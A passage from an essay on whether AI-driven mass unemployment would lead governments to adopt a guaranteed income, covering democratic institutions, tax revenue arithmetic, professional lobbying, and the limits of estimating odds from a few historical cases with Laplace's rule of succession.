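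But the argument is weaker for democracies than for dictatorships. Carl Benedikt Frey, the economist behind the 47 percent estimate, points out in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Learning From Automation Anxiety of the Past* that the English machine-breakers of the Industrial Revolution failed largely because they had no political power. Britain made destroying machinery punishable by death in 1769. Workers today can vote, which may give them influence even when they cannot strike.

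Drago and Laine's own evidence supports this conclusion. They cite a study in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries that were already strongly democratic did not. Norway saved its oil money in a fund now worth more than $300,000 per resident. Drago and Laine warn that few countries could copy Norway, which had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil. But the rich democracies are in a similar position to Norway's as AI arrives, since they have had elections, courts and welfare states for generations.

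Kulveit and colleagues would reply that democratic institutions can remain formally in place while losing their power. If that happens slowly, voters could win an income guarantee most easily while employers and governments still need them. But governments have generally waited for high unemployment before doing anything large, and by then, on the pessimistic view, voters' bargaining position would already be getting worse.

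*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two pessimistic scenarios, points out that both assume uninterrupted technological progress while people gradually lose influence. A financial crash, a war or a public backlash could interrupt that progress. The fastest and most generous response in the record followed a sudden shock, so an interruption might give people a chance to respond that a gradual loss of influence would not.

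### Money, blame and professional workers

A government facing mass unemployment from AI would have some advantages over its predecessors. For example, output would probably be high, unlike in the 1930s, so there would be more to share.

Governments would still have to collect the money from different taxpayers. Corporate taxes brought in only 11.5 percent of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, while income tax and social contributions, mostly on wages, brought in about half. Suppose AI halved the wage bill and the taxes on it. Revenue would fall by about 25 points, and to fill the gap corporate taxes would have to rise to

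11.5 + 25 = 36.5 percent

of the old total, or more than three times what they raise now. Norway already gets about 30 percent of its revenue from oil, so this is possible if profits grow as wages shrink. It is harder if companies can move their profits abroad, or if each government fears that a high tax will drive AI investment elsewhere. Drago and Laine expect that fear to discourage any country from paying for a basic income with such a tax.

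People who lose their jobs to AI would also have someone to blame. Nobody in particular invented cybernation, but a handful of companies sell the most capable AI systems, and their executives have predicted job losses. Survey experiments suggest that people want stronger action when they can blame someone for a layoff. But blame does not reliably lead to a guaranteed income. Voters who blame AI companies may want to restrict or tax them, as worried workers already do, and the revenue from an AI tax could go to something other than payments to the unemployed.

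Who loses their jobs may matter more. In the 2010s, economists expected automation to hit the low-paid hardest. Furman cited an estimate that 83 percent of jobs paying less than $20 an hour were at high risk, compared with 4 percent of those paying more than $40. The people Tawil calls "the alarmed" now expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar work within about a decade, and senior lawyers' fees, which often exceed $1,000 an hour, give firms a strong reason to try. Professionals vote more than most people, know how to lobby and have friends in government. They are also hard to dismiss as lazy, and suspicion of people who could work but don't did a lot to defeat Nixon's plan.

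However, professionals may use that influence for themselves. Doctors and lawyers already have licensing rules that limit who can do their work, so they could ask for stricter rules instead of an income for everyone. Like the dockworkers' bargain, this could protect current members and leave newcomers with nothing.

### How little a few cases can prove

It is tempting to turn the record into a probability. The mathematician Laplace proposed a simple way of doing so, now called the rule of succession. If something has happened in s cases out of n, the rule puts the chance that it will happen in the next case at

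(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

The rule starts by treating every underlying success rate between 0 and 100 percent as equally likely, then gives more weight to the rates that best explain the cases. This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data, so the estimate never reaches 0 or 100 percent.

Suppose a case counts as a success if a government introduced a lasting income floor for everyone of working age, whether or not they worked. The 1930s and the seven finished episodes since the 1960s make eight cases, leaving out generative AI because its outcome is still open. None was a success, so the estimate is

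(0 + 1) ÷ (8 + 2) = 10 percent.

Only three of the eight involved mass unemployment: the United States in the 1930s, Western Europe in the 1980s and the pandemic. Using only those gives

(0 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2) = 20 percent.

The estimate has doubled, although the three cases contain no success. This is because the calculation has lost five failures, and the two imaginary cases now make up two fifths of the data instead of one fifth. Using only these three cases is probably better, since the five others show what governments do when most people have jobs. But three cases are so few that a small change in the definition of success matters more than anything else:

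| What counts as a success | Successes in 3 cases | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A lasting income floor for everyone of working age | 0 | 20% |
| The same, but accepting France's minimum income, which excluded most people under 25 | 1 | 40% |
| The same, but also accepting the temporary payments of 2020 and 2021 | 2 | 60% |
| Any large public response to the unemployment | 3 | 80% |

Even with a settled definition, the estimate is very uncertain. With one success in three cases, the same assumptions put 90 percent of the probability on underlying rates between about 10 and 75 percent. There are no cases of mass unemployment caused by machines, so the rule gives (0 + 1) ÷ (0 + 2), or 50 percent, which is just its starting assumption.

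Laplace's rule also assumes the cases are independent, but they are not. Congress could raise unemployment benefits within weeks in 2020 because unemployment insurance had existed since 1935. The defeat of Nixon's plan helped produce the tax credit for low-paid parents that the government still pays. Britain, France and the Netherlands went through the same world recession, so they could be counted as one case or three. Counting them separately makes five cases of mass unemployment, and the estimate under the strictest definition drops to 1 ÷ 7, or 14 percent.

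Cases that influence one another carry less information than the same number of independent ones, so the real uncertainty is wider than the formula implies. The rule also assumes that the next case will resemble the earlier ones, which Kulveit and colleagues deny. If they are right, even a hundred cases from economies that needed workers would not help much in predicting the next one.

### Forecasts with a number attached

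People who predict a guaranteed income have usually done so without numbers. Altman, Musk and Yang gave no dates for the basic income they predicted in the 2010s, and Musk's "pretty good chance" could mean 55 percent or 80 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately give no probabilities for their vision of AI, which they describe as the median outcome.

A numerical forecast would be easier to check, but only if the question is a good one. Narayanan and Kapoor criticize forecasters for defining milestones narrowly to avoid arguments about the result. The forecasting site Metaculus, for example, defined "human-machine intelligence parity" by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science, and forecasters gave it a 95 percent chance by 2040. Forecasters could make the same mistake with guaranteed income. If someone had asked in 2024 whether any country would have a nationwide universal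 basic income by 2030, the answer would already be yes because of the Marshall Islands, whose payments have nothing to do with automation.

A more informative question would name a large economy, a date and a minimum payment, and would require that healthy adults without jobs could claim the money indefinitely. It would also need a companion question about what happens if unemployment stays above, say, 10 percent for a year. Leaving aside the small chance of a guarantee without mass unemployment,

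chance of a guarantee = chance of mass unemployment × chance of a guarantee if it comes.

Someone who sees a 20 percent chance of mass unemployment, and a 40 percent chance that governments would respond to it with a guaranteed income, should forecast a 0.2 × 0.4 = 8 percent chance of both. Someone who sees an 80 percent chance of mass unemployment but only a 10 percent chance of that response should also forecast 8 percent. The first person has a fairly high opinion of governments but doubts that mass unemployment will happen, while the second expects it and doubts that governments would respond with a guaranteed income.
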